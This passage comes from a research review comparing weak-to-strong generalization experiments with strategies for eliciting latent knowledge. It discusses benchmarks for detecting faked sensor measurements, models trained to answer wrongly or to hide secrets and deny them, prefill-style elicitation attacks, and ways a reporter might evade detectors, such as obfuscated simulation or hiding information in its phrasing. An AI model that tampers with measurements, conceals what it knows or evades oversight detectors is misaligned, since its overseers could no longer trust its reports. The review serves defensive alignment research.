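For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently got it right. They trained students on correctly labeled questions up to various levels of difficulty, keeping the number of examples fixed. Including harder questions generally raised accuracy, although large models trained only on easy ones often did well.

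The researchers also tried to clean up the weak labels by keeping only the 5% to 20% that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. One possible reason is that the remaining examples were too few or too easy to make up for the discarded ones.

Later studies disagree about how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several of them. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy data often worked about as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that language models finetuned on easy data did not necessarily do well on harder tasks, but that reward models could. The reward model result is more encouraging for ELK, since a reporter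 also judges another system's output.

In a more detailed test, Kordi and colleagues used the answers of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of questions in six datasets, and sorted each dataset's questions into ten levels. They then finetuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Finetuning helped most at neighboring levels and less at more distant ones. When the gap was large, it sometimes made a model worse.

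However, their hard questions are hard for models, whereas ELK is about questions that are hard for people and easy for the model. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between these two kinds of difficulty. The strongest correlation between a human-based measure and difficulty for models was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics dataset, and most were much weaker. Their results therefore don't show how well a reporter would do on questions that the model can answer and people can't.

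The training method also seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that after training on simpler problems, models improved on more complex ones with every method tested except plain supervised finetuning. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, worked best. Plain supervised finetuning is the standard method in weak-to-strong experiments and the closest to ELK's simplest strategy.

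### Pretraining leakage

Pretraining leakage occurs when pretraining data contains human-level answers to the tasks later used as tests. Burns and colleagues thought the GPT-4 family's pretraining data very likely included, in some form, simple science questions like those in the SciQ dataset. A superhuman model may instead have learned its most important knowledge by predicting raw data or by trial and error, rather than from text that states it. Such knowledge could be harder to elicit, so experiments with leakage may give results that are too optimistic.

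Redwood Research, an AI safety group, raised a related concern in *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*. It thinks that asking a model whether there is a diamond in the vault would probably elicit what people think, because no text in the model's pretraining data pairs that question with an answer that required superhuman understanding.

Leakage may also make prompting look better than it is. On many language tasks, prompting the largest models Burns and colleagues tested with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as finetuning. They suspected that leakage helped prompting more than finetuning, because prompting may work best on the kinds of questions the model has often seen.

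In chess, the models' pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher. Some large students trained by much weaker supervisors chose the right move less often than the same models with no finetuning. PGR can't show this drop because it compares the student with its supervisor and the ceiling model, not with the same model before finetuning. Suppose the supervisor scores 20%, the student before finetuning 40% and the ceiling model 60%. If training on weak labels lowers the student's score to 35%, its PGR is still 15/40, or about 0.38.

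Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment on images to avoid leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which correctly labelled 56.6% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. They froze each network, trained a linear probe on its activations using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested the probe on another 10,000.

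| DINO student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Neither student was pretrained on class labels, so the improvement can't have come from memorized answers. The more accurate student recovered less of its performance gap, but two students are too few to establish a trend.

The experiment is still easier than ELK in other ways. People can recognize most of these objects, so the students' latent knowledge was not superhuman. The students had also not been trained to predict AlexNet's mistakes, so imitation saliency was probably low.

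### Tampering and optimization

Weak-to-strong experiments are easier than the eliciting latent knowledge setting because they leave out tampering and the planner. A small model misjudges a chess position because it is weak, whereas the SmartVault's owner may be looking at footage from a rigged camera. The experiments also have no planner searching for inputs on which the student is wrong. Such a search can make rare mistakes common.

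But sensors can also provide clues that an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment lacks. In *Measurement tampering detection*, a December 2023 post, Redwood described tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization and argued that it was more likely to be solvable than the general problem. Redwood assumed that the sensors would give enough information if nobody tampered with them, so sensor errors from other causes wouldn't matter.

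Redwood hoped to use two features of tampering:

- **Failed attempts may leave evidence.** If an AI hacks one of two cameras, the footage from the two will disagree.
- **Successful attempts may work differently inside the model.** Two working cameras agree because both are filming the same diamond, while two hacked cameras agree because someone made the fake footage match.

If a model has learned to predict the sensors accurately, its internal computation might reflect these differences. Redwood was not sure it would, and had not found a definition precise enough to tell whether a given dataset had the right structure.

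A commenter on the post objected that detecting bad behavior is less than 5% of the problem, and the rest is building an AI that doesn't behave badly. If developers penalize whatever the detector flags as tampering, training may produce a strategy that has most of the same effects but falls outside the detector's definition. Redwood replied that human raters would still review what the AI did and its effects, so the detector would only have to catch interference with that review. Redwood hoped such interference would look distinctive inside the model. Testing this would require training an AI that gains from tampering.

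### Familiar concepts and known answers

Weak-to-strong tasks use categories that people have already defined and put into words, such as positive and negative reviews or correct and incorrect answers, though the student may represent these categories differently from its supervisor. ELK also has to deal with ontology mismatch, where the predictor reasons in concepts that don't correspond neatly to human ones. Weak-to-strong experiments are easier because this problem is nearly absent from them.

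The ImageNet experiment tests this only slightly. DINO learned its features without human categories, but a linear probe trained on correct labels still reached 74.9% accuracy with the better student, so those categories were fairly easy to read from the features. Everyday objects are an undemanding test, though, and a predictor's concepts for some unfamiliar way of defeating a security system might be harder to read.

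Even a change of notation can make a learned procedure transfer poorly. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found that training in one representation produced gains close to zero or negative in another, until the researchers used a two-stage training curriculum. Translating between different concepts is probably harder than translating between different ways of writing the same problem.

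The correct answers that researchers use for scoring make it much easier to find a method that works, but they don't make elicitation itself easier as long as they aren't used in training or in choosing settings.

A testbed for ELK also needs correct answers, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a method worked. Its designers therefore have to set up facts that they know but that the training labels don't reveal. They can fake the evidence and record what really happened, or train a model to conceal or misstate something it knows.

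### Faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes four datasets that Redwood built to test whether methods can detect faked measurements. Each dataset has a trusted part, where every measurement matches the truth, and a larger untrusted part, where the measurements can all be positive even though the desired outcome did not occur. A method can use the measurements from both parts but not the correct answers for the untrusted part. The split between the two parts reproduces ELK's shift from cases people understand to cases they don't.

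One dataset turns the SmartVault into Python code. The vault is a list containing a diamond object. One to four "protector" actions and three to five "robber" actions change the list or the code around it. Three checks then test the vault's greatest shine and hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to always pass.

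Roger and colleagues trained models to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to turn these predictors into tampering detectors. They scored each detector by how often it rated a real success above a faked one, so guessing would score 0.5. For comparison, they trained a probe on the correct answers.

| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Three checks on a Python list | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
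| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story make its profit target? | GPT-4's predictions of what three audits would find | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | The best method beat the baselines but fell short of the comparison probe |
| Function correctness | Is the program correct? | Results of test cases | No method beat the simplest baselines |

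The best method on most datasets trained a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagreed, which is a sign of failed tampering. The hope was that the probe would also recognize cases where all the measurements had been faked.

The paper describes the results on the diamond dataset inconsistently. It reports in one place that no method came close to the probe trained on correct answers, and in another that four methods nearly matched it. The failure on function correctness is hard to interpret because the model had trouble predicting the test results and did poorly even when trained on the correct answers, so it may not have had much latent knowledge to elicit.

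The stories produced the most worrying result for ELK. Probes trained only on trusted examples, which were easy cases with correct labels, scored below 0.5 on the hard cases, so they tended to rate faked successes above real ones.

Redwood's *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* argues that detecting such tampering reliably would solve "average-case narrow ELK" in nearly all cases, provided that people can measure the outcome they want when there is no tampering. Detection would be less useful for work such as alignment research, where people may be unable to judge the intermediate results.

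These datasets include misleading sensors but no planner. Roger and colleagues created the tampering themselves instead of training an AI to evade the detectors. In the diamond dataset, they wrote the 76 templates for difficult actions by hand, so a method might succeed by relying on patterns that real tampering wouldn't have.

There may also be tampering that no efficient method can distinguish from the real thing. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers this possibility, using tests for prime numbers as an example. Some quick tests pass every prime but also a few non-primes. A model might predict that a number will pass without containing any easily found sign of whether the number is prime. Alignment Research Center acknowledged that such an example might interest only theorists, but one case is enough to matter under a worst-case standard,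 and success on datasets where the tampering is detectable can't rule one out.

### Models taught to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In one task, the model had to say whether a sum was right, and with Bob in the prompt it accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The team produced 96 quirky models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

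The main test combined two of ELK's difficulties. The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. A probe could fit the training labels by tracking the truth or by predicting what the model was about to say, since the two were the same for Alice. The researchers could tell which it had learned only from its results on Bob's questions. The ambiguity is like ELK's, except that the bad probe predicts the model's output instead of a human's belief.

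Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by the probability that they rated a randomly chosen true statement above a false one. They adapted PGR to these scores, using a probe trained on Bob's answers as the lower limit and one trained on Alice's correct answers as the upper limit. The lower limit averaged 0.53 and the upper limit 0.87. The best kind of probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. Without the shift from easy to hard questions, the best probe recovered 89%.

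Results varied widely around this average. The best kind of probe recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on SciQ. On two other datasets, the models hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so the gap was too small for PGR to be very informative.

The network layer that the probe read also mattered. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the kind of question the probes were trained on. This rule doesn't require labels for Bob's questions, so developers could also use it in a real case.

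In other respects, the test is easier than ELK. The team finetuned the models on correct answers for Alice, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, and the questions are about familiar things. Small changes to the training made elicitation harder. Excluding the largest models, the best kind of probe recovered 76% of the gap when the team finetuned a small set of added parameters, and 69% when they finetuned the whole model.

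*MechELK* (2026) uses the quirky models as a benchmark alongside TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models trained on human text tend to repeat falsehoods. Repeating a popular misconception is closer to human simulation than Bob's arithmetic is, but leakage is a problem again because the model's training data may also include the correction. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as evidence that probes can recover the truth, but its own method trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows.

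### Models that keep secrets

Other recent testbeds use models that act on a fact but won't state it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the prompt or the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

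Later that year, the team extended the idea in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025), adding a model that follows an encoded instruction without revealing it and one that tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller model, acting as an auditor, tried to guess the secret with help from various elicitation techniques. This is also a weak-to-strong arrangement, but the weak model audits the strong one instead of training it.

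The most effective techniques didn't need access to the model's internals. The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it finish, or had it write the user's next message instead of its own. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded over 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They worked less well with the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word. Asking for it in another language helped.

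A secret word is much easier to check than an undetectable theft, because once the model reveals the word, anyone can understand it and compare it with the hints. The models had also learned to withhold a fact, but ELK's reporter can be wrong without doing so. The models that Finke and colleagues built in 2026 are closer to the ELK setting because they withhold answers that their overseer seems not to know.

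Planting a secret can also make it too easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their model types without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, and techniques that read the internals worked unrealistically well. For the final version, they added ten unrelated examples for each one that conveyed the secret. They still warned that knowledge from longer and more varied training might be spread more widely through the model, and so be harder to extract.

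## Which weak-to-strong techniques correspond to strategies proposed for eliciting latent knowledge?

Several weak-to-strong techniques resemble strategies that ARC proposed for ELK and then rejected because it found a counterexample. Some of the matches are close and others are loose:

| Weak-to-strong technique | Nearest ELK strategy | How the strategy could fail | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
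| Early stopping, weight decay, low-rank updates | Penalize complex reporters | With a huge predictor, translating can take more than simulating a person | No gain from weight decay or low-rank updates in 2023 |
| Probes on inner layers | Penalize reading "downstream" variables | What people will believe may be settled before what is true | Usually worse than finetuning on weak labels |
| Consistency losses | Penalize inconsistent answers across inputs | A bad reporter can learn to look consistent | No gain from rephrasing in 2023; part of a method that reached a PGR of 0.93 in 2026 |
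| Bootstrapping through intermediate models | Use AI to improve people's understanding (loose match) | Gradient descent may learn things more cheaply than assisted research can | Helped in chess, but little or not at all elsewhere |
| Confidence loss | None close | It also strengthens simulation | Median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Modelling the supervisor's errors | Penalize reporters that help predict people (loose match) | A simulator can be too scrambled to recognize | PGR of 0.78 |
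| Generative finetuning | None | | PGR rose by 10 to 20 points on reward modelling |

Christiano and colleagues looked for regularizers and for better training data, which a human simulator would fail to fit. A regularizer is an extra penalty added to the loss, meant here to make the human simulator score worse than the direct translator. With correct labels the two reporters fit the data equally well, so even a small penalty would decide between them. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the labels contain learnable mistakes, so a model that imitates the weak supervisor fits them better than one that answers correctly, and the penalty has to outweigh that advantage. A technique could therefore fail in these experiments and still work in the setting ARC considered.

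### Preferring simple reporters

A direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor, whereas a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons about the world. The translator seems simpler, so Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complexity through early stopping, which ends training before the model has fitted the finer patterns in the data, or weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero. They also suggested training a separate reporter for a single question. A translator for "Is the diamond in the room?" needs only a few concepts, but a simulator still needs most of the human model.

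However, the simulator's size depends only on the human's model, which stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's size may grow without limit.

Their most precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they recognize objects by their behavior, such as moving diagonally. A reporter that translates must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. A reporter that simulates a person needs only the rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is the simpler of the two if the objects are large enough.

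Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also tried low-rank updates, which restrict finetuning to limited changes in each layer. None gave a significant improvement, but the tests were preliminary and the team didn't fully tune each method. They noted that their students were already bad at imitating their supervisors. Regularization might matter more for a student that could fit the weak labels well, as a superhuman model could probably fit human labels.

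Early stopping looks more promising, although finding the best moment to stop took correct labels.

Another option is to penalize computation time instead of size. A human simulator has to work out what a person would infer, even to answer one question, while a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. The translator could keep this speed advantage as predictors grow, because a larger predictor makes more of these inferences in advance.

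The translator's advantage disappears if the inferences a person would make are easy to reproduce. The simulator then needs only a fixed amount of computation, and translating a large enough predictor will take more. Harder training questions might help, but only if they are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. An encrypted message, for instance, could be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample was more hopeful than the earlier ones, and suggested looking for a dataset that would give the translator a large enough advantage.

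### Reading from earlier layers

A linear probe is about as simple and fast as a reporter can be, since it only adds up weighted activations. Researchers can also choose which layer it reads, which resembles another of ARC's strategies.

A human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while a translator can use variables computed earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed penalizing a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads, as well as for its own computation. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen that later rips. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the camera will show the rip.

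But suppose a more careful robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people won't believe there was a theft, even though it may still be unclear whether there will be one. A reporter under pressure to answer early could stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, several entrants proposed limiting which activations a reporter could read. One version gives each of many reporters a random subset, in the hope that some subsets contain enough to translate but not enough to simulate. This fails if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation, because nearly every subset that allows translation will then also allow simulation.

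The best experimental support for reading earlier layers comes from Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models, where probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth but probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's output. We would expect this if a model computes the truth first and its output last. It's less clear which layers would contain a prediction of human belief, because a model might compute that early and use it for many purposes.

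EleutherAI found that, with weak labels, probes on a middle layer of Llama 3 8B (layer 16 of 32) generally did worse than ordinary training. Some of the probes used logistic regression, and others labelled each example according to the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. Probes on layers near the beginning and end did slightly worse still. The experiment tested only part of ARC's idea, because it did not penalize the probes for the computation that produced the activations they read.

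### Checking answers against each other

A human simulator generates a convincing answer to each question separately, so its answers may be inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues imagined two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with tampering that nobody could see. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first is probably simulating a person.

They also described a subtler check. Suppose some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, and this helps corrupt the camera in a way people don't understand. For these plans, the predictor expects tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence of the diamond 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of them. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers the two explanations equally likely. The reporters' answers over many such plans would look like this:

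| | Tampering | Diamond defended | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% |

If the simulator's two events were independent, both would happen in about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.25). They happen together much less often because a person who accepts one explanation for the safe-looking diamond no longer needs the other. This pattern comes from the person's reasoning rather than the vault, so training could penalize it.

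A bad reporter could find such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, and that with a very large predictor, cheating could take less computation than translating. But they thought this argument was far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested a much simpler check. They had students rephrase each question and penalized them for answering the two versions differently. This did not improve results on the language datasets they tried. The result is only weak evidence about ARC's strategy, because people usually give the same answer to a rephrased question, and a good simulation of them would too.

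Some contest entrants proposed a related rule, that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes a little. In a series of thefts, for instance, a robber might put a fake screen in front of the camera faster each time. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the simulator's answer switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's answer stays "stolen". But the Alignment Research Center found that the rule fails if small changes in the predictor don't correspond to small changes in the world. For example, if the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but reverses its meaning.

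One of the methods discovered by Anthropic's agents in 2026 used consistency with far more success. It reached a PGR of 0.93 on the task of choosing the better of two chatbot replies, not far below the agents' best score of 0.97. As Wen and colleagues describe it, the method works as follows:

1. **Find a consistent direction.** Show the untrained student each pair of replies in both orders. Without using labels, train a probe on each layer to find a direction in the activations that gives consistent answers when the replies swap places (a technique called contrast-consistent search), and keep the best layer. The probe can't tell which end of this direction means "better", so choose the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.
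2. **Reweight the labels.** Where the probe and the supervisor agree, give the example a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. Where they disagree, give it very little weight. Sample a new training set using these weights.
3. **Finetune briefly.** Train the student for one pass on the new set.
4. **Refine by trial and error.** Make small random changes to the finetuned parameters and score the results on 200 unlabelled examples. Move the parameters in the directions that score better, and repeat.
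5. **Combine 16 runs.** Discard the most extreme 15% of predictions at each end and average the rest.

The score in step 4 rewards answers that are both confident and unaffected by order. Let *p* be the student's probability that reply A is better when A comes first, and *q* its probability that B is better when B comes first. The score for one pair is then:

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|.

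If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.15, the student prefers A in both orders and scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the method is good at removing a bias towards the first reply.

It can't remove a bias that doesn't depend on order. A student that always chose the longer reply with complete confidence would get a perfect score of 1, and so would one that always predicted a particular person's mistaken preference. Protection against these biases comes mainly from the first three steps, where the weak labels and the student's own representations have to point towards the right concept. The method has too many parts for its overall score to show how much each one contributed.

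### Improving the supervisor

ARC's other strategies are meant to make the labels harder for a human simulator to fit. The simplest is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagined a camera with 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks for three others and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer would get this case wrong.

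But a reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100. That reporter would match every label the operator could provide and still miss an attack that exploits physics no person knows about.

A more ambitious strategy is to have AI assistants do research and explain the results, to help people learn what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that such assistants could be safe and honest. Even then, gradient descent might acquire some knowledge with far less computation than anything resembling scientific research would need. For example, training a model to explain why a protein folds as it does could take much more computation than training one only to predict its shape. The strategy would then exceed ARC's limit on extra computation, and a reporter could simulate the best-informed person possible within that limit.

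To avoid this, they considered a speculative technique called imitative generalization, which searches directly for the change to a person's model of the world that would let the person make the best predictions. The danger is ontology mismatch. The best model might have no concept of a diamond, so people could make excellent predictions with it but not use them to answer the question.

Bootstrapping is a loose counterpart to the AI-assisted strategy. The weakest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, and so on. Both methods close a large gap in small steps, but bootstrapping doesn't improve the original supervisor's understanding. Three prizewinning entries in the contest proposed training a sequence of reporters, which may match bootstrapping more closely.

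Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess, placing two models between the supervisor and the final student and using 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy kept rising with bootstrapping as students became much larger than their supervisors, whereas it levelled off with ordinary training.

A made-up example shows why small steps can help. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles and the largest student has a ceiling of 80%. If PGR over such a wide gap is only 5%, the student reaches 23%. Now add two intermediate models with ceilings of 40% and 60%, and suppose each step recovers 40% of the gap:

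- The first model reaches 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 28%.
- The second reaches 28 + 0.4 × 32 = 40.8%.
- The largest reaches 40.8 + 0.4 × 39.2 ≈ 56.5%.

The overall PGR is about 0.61. This is optimistic, because the gap gets wider at each step and PGR would probably fall.

Bootstrapping in small steps helps only if PGR is higher for small gaps than for large ones. That was true in chess, but on language tasks and reward modelling PGR stayed about the same or rose as the gap widened. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. It can also spread mistakes, because if the first student learns to predict its supervisor's beliefs, those predictions become the next student's labels.

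Critic training is closer to what ARC had in mind, because the strong model's critiques help the supervisor judge. Wen and colleagues tuned it and three other methods by hand, with little success.

### The confidence loss

ARC's closest proposal to the confidence loss is in its appendix on data errors, which suggests rechecking or discarding labels that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. The confidence loss does something similar automatically, by mixing the student's own prediction into every label. ARC proposed nothing closer, since a reporter trained on correct labels doesn't need to override them.

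Let *p* be the student's probability that the answer is "yes". For a target *t*, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, CE(*p*, *t*) = −*t* ln *p* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* equals *t*. Burns and colleagues added a second term:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(*p*, weak label) + α × CE(*p*, hardened answer).

The hardened answer is the student's current answer rounded to 1 ("yes") if *p* is above some threshold and to 0 ("no") otherwise. The weight α determines how much it counts. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a mixed target:

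target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened answer.

Suppose α is 0.75, the threshold is 0.5 and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3:

| Student's probability of "yes" | Hardened answer | Target with the confidence loss | Target with plain finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.075 | 0.3 |

Plain finetuning pulls both answers towards 0.3. The confidence loss pushes the first slightly further towards "yes" and the second a long way towards "no".

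With α at 0.75, a student that leans towards "yes" always gets a target of at least 0.75, whatever the weak label is. The weak label can make the student less sure, but it can't move the target below 0.5. Burns and colleagues increased α steadily from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest, α passed 0.5 about 13% of the way through training, and until then a confident weak label could still move the target below 0.5. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early on, when they can indicate which concept the task calls for, and the student's own answers have more influence later.

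In the real experiments, the team set the threshold separately for each batch, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the student's answers counted as "yes". If half of them were above 0.6, an answer of 0.55 would count as "no". This relied on knowing that the datasets contained equal numbers of each answer. Setting the threshold this way usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few cases.

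The owner of a SmartVault wouldn't know what share of plans involve tampering. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues suggested estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions, but a human supervisor would miss every theft nobody could detect.

No term in the formula depends on whether the answer is true. Suppose a reporter is given footage from a rigged camera and assigns "the diamond is there" a probability of 0.8 because that's what people would believe. Its target is 0.825 even if the label, perhaps from an unusually careful person, is only 0.3. The loss strengthens whichever concept the student's predictions already favor, including simulation of the supervisor. This is consistent with the experiment that put the supervisor's answer in the student's prompt, where the confidence loss recovered very little of the performance gap.

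The large gains in 2023 therefore depended on the students as well as the method. On most of the language tasks, the largest student must already have leaned towards the right answer. The confidence loss also reduced the decline in accuracy later in training. With plain finetuning and a wide gap between supervisor and student, stopping when the student was most accurate gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) about 15 points higher than using the weak labels to decide when to stop. With the confidence loss, the difference was only about 5 points.

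The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students. EleutherAI found at most a small benefit with its smaller pair of models. The loss did better on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135). Results were no more convincing for two variations, one that left the student's answer unrounded and one that trained only on examples the student was unsure about. EleutherAI noted that the 2023 results also showed little effect at roughly these sizes, and that larger models might benefit more.

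### Modelling the supervisor's mistakes

The confidence loss treats every disagreement in the same way. Another of the agents' methods estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each kind of question, and uses that to infer the true label. This is the method that reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task but brought no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues describe these steps:

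1. Ask the untrained student to compare each pair of replies, using several prompts and both orders. Its average preference gives a first estimate of the answer, and the spread shows how stable that preference is.
2. Fit a model of the supervisor's errors. Given the true answer, this model predicts how likely the supervisor is to give each label, based on features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student agrees.
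3. Combine the student's estimate with the weak label using Bayes' rule, which gives a probability for each possible answer.
4. Train the student on these probabilities. Use its new answers to re-estimate the supervisor's errors, and go through the last two steps again.

For example, suppose the student thinks there is a 70% chance that the answer is "yes", and the supervisor says "no". How much this should change the estimate depends on the supervisor's record with similar questions:

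| Supervisor on similar questions | Chance of saying "no" if the truth is "yes" | Chance of saying "no" if the truth is "no" | New probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 10% | 90% | 21% |
| No better than guessing | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Usually wrong | 80% | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, the supervisor's "no" makes "yes" more likely. The method in effect learns to simulate the supervisor so it can discount the supervisor's mistakes. Systematic errors are the dangerous ones in ordinary training because a student can learn to copy them, but this method uses their pattern to help correct them.

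The method estimates the supervisor's error rates without correct labels, by choosing the rates that make the weak labels most probable given the student's current predictions. If the student's initial predictions are mostly right, its disagreements with the supervisor will reveal where the supervisor goes wrong. But if the student already predicts the supervisor's labels, errors included, the method will overestimate the supervisor's reliability and treat their shared mistakes as correct.

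When a theft is undetectable, people looking at the footage say the diamond is there whether or not someone has stolen it. Their label carries no information about the theft, so even a perfect model of their errors would give it no weight. A reporter that began with a 70% chance of theft would stay at 70%, and one that began by predicting human belief would stay just as wrong. The method needs a first answer that already reflects what the model knows, and ELK is the problem of getting that answer.

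Some contest entrants proposed training a reporter that would be useless for predicting people, for instance by giving its activations to a second model and penalizing the reporter if that model could predict human behavior from them. The Alignment Research Center replied that training could produce an obfuscated simulator, whose computation is too scrambled for another model to reuse easily. The scrambling would add some complexity, but the result could still be simpler than a translator. The agents' method explicitly builds a separate simulator, so it doesn't have to find a hidden one, but it also can't show whether the student contains a simulator of its own.

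### Ideas without a counterpart

Some of ARC's strategies don't resemble anything that Burns and colleagues, EleutherAI, or Wen and colleagues describe testing. The most distinctive one penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor's variables, so it gives nonsense answers if those variables change. A human simulator needs only the predicted video and the actions, so it will work with any predictor that represents those in the same way.

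Because nobody can count the predictors that a reporter would work with, Christiano and colleagues proposed searching for the simplest predictor that would still make the reporter's answers look plausible. They would penalize the reporter if that predictor was much simpler than the real one. They thought researchers could run the search alongside ordinary training to limit the extra computation.

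The counterexample is a reporter that memorizes what its predictor looks like. It simulates a person if the predictor matches and outputs nonsense otherwise, so it works with only that predictor. If the predictor is complicated, memorizing it makes the reporter complicated too, and a complexity penalty could rule out the reporter. But a predictor can be enormous and still have a short description, like a simulation of countless atoms that all obey the same few laws.

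Many contest entrants suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI with some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations. They hoped that honest answers would be the most useful. However, the reporter could instead encode useful information in its answers by varying its phrasing or by making up answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

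Christiano and colleagues also advised anyone who had to deal with a powerful model at short notice to train many reporters with different data and regularizers, and to treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm people wouldn't have raised is probably not simulating them, so it deserves attention even if most of the others disagree. They warned that this reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing.

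The agents' consistency method also combines many models, but it discards the most extreme predictions before averaging the rest. If 15 of its 16 runs predicted that the diamond was safe and one predicted that it was gone, the method would discard the warning. Trimming makes sense when the goal is high average accuracy and an outlier is usually a mistake. When guarding a vault, it is better to reject one plan over a false alarm than to miss a theft and lose the diamond.

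There are also weak-to-strong techniques with no ELK counterpart. Three of the agents' other methods mainly choose which weak labels to trust:

- One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's own representations, for instance because similar examples had the same label.
- Another, with a PGR of 0.68, trained first on the half that the supervisor was most confident about and then on everything.
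- A third, with a PGR of 0.62, measured how much easier each label became to predict during training, and moved the labels that improved least towards 50%.

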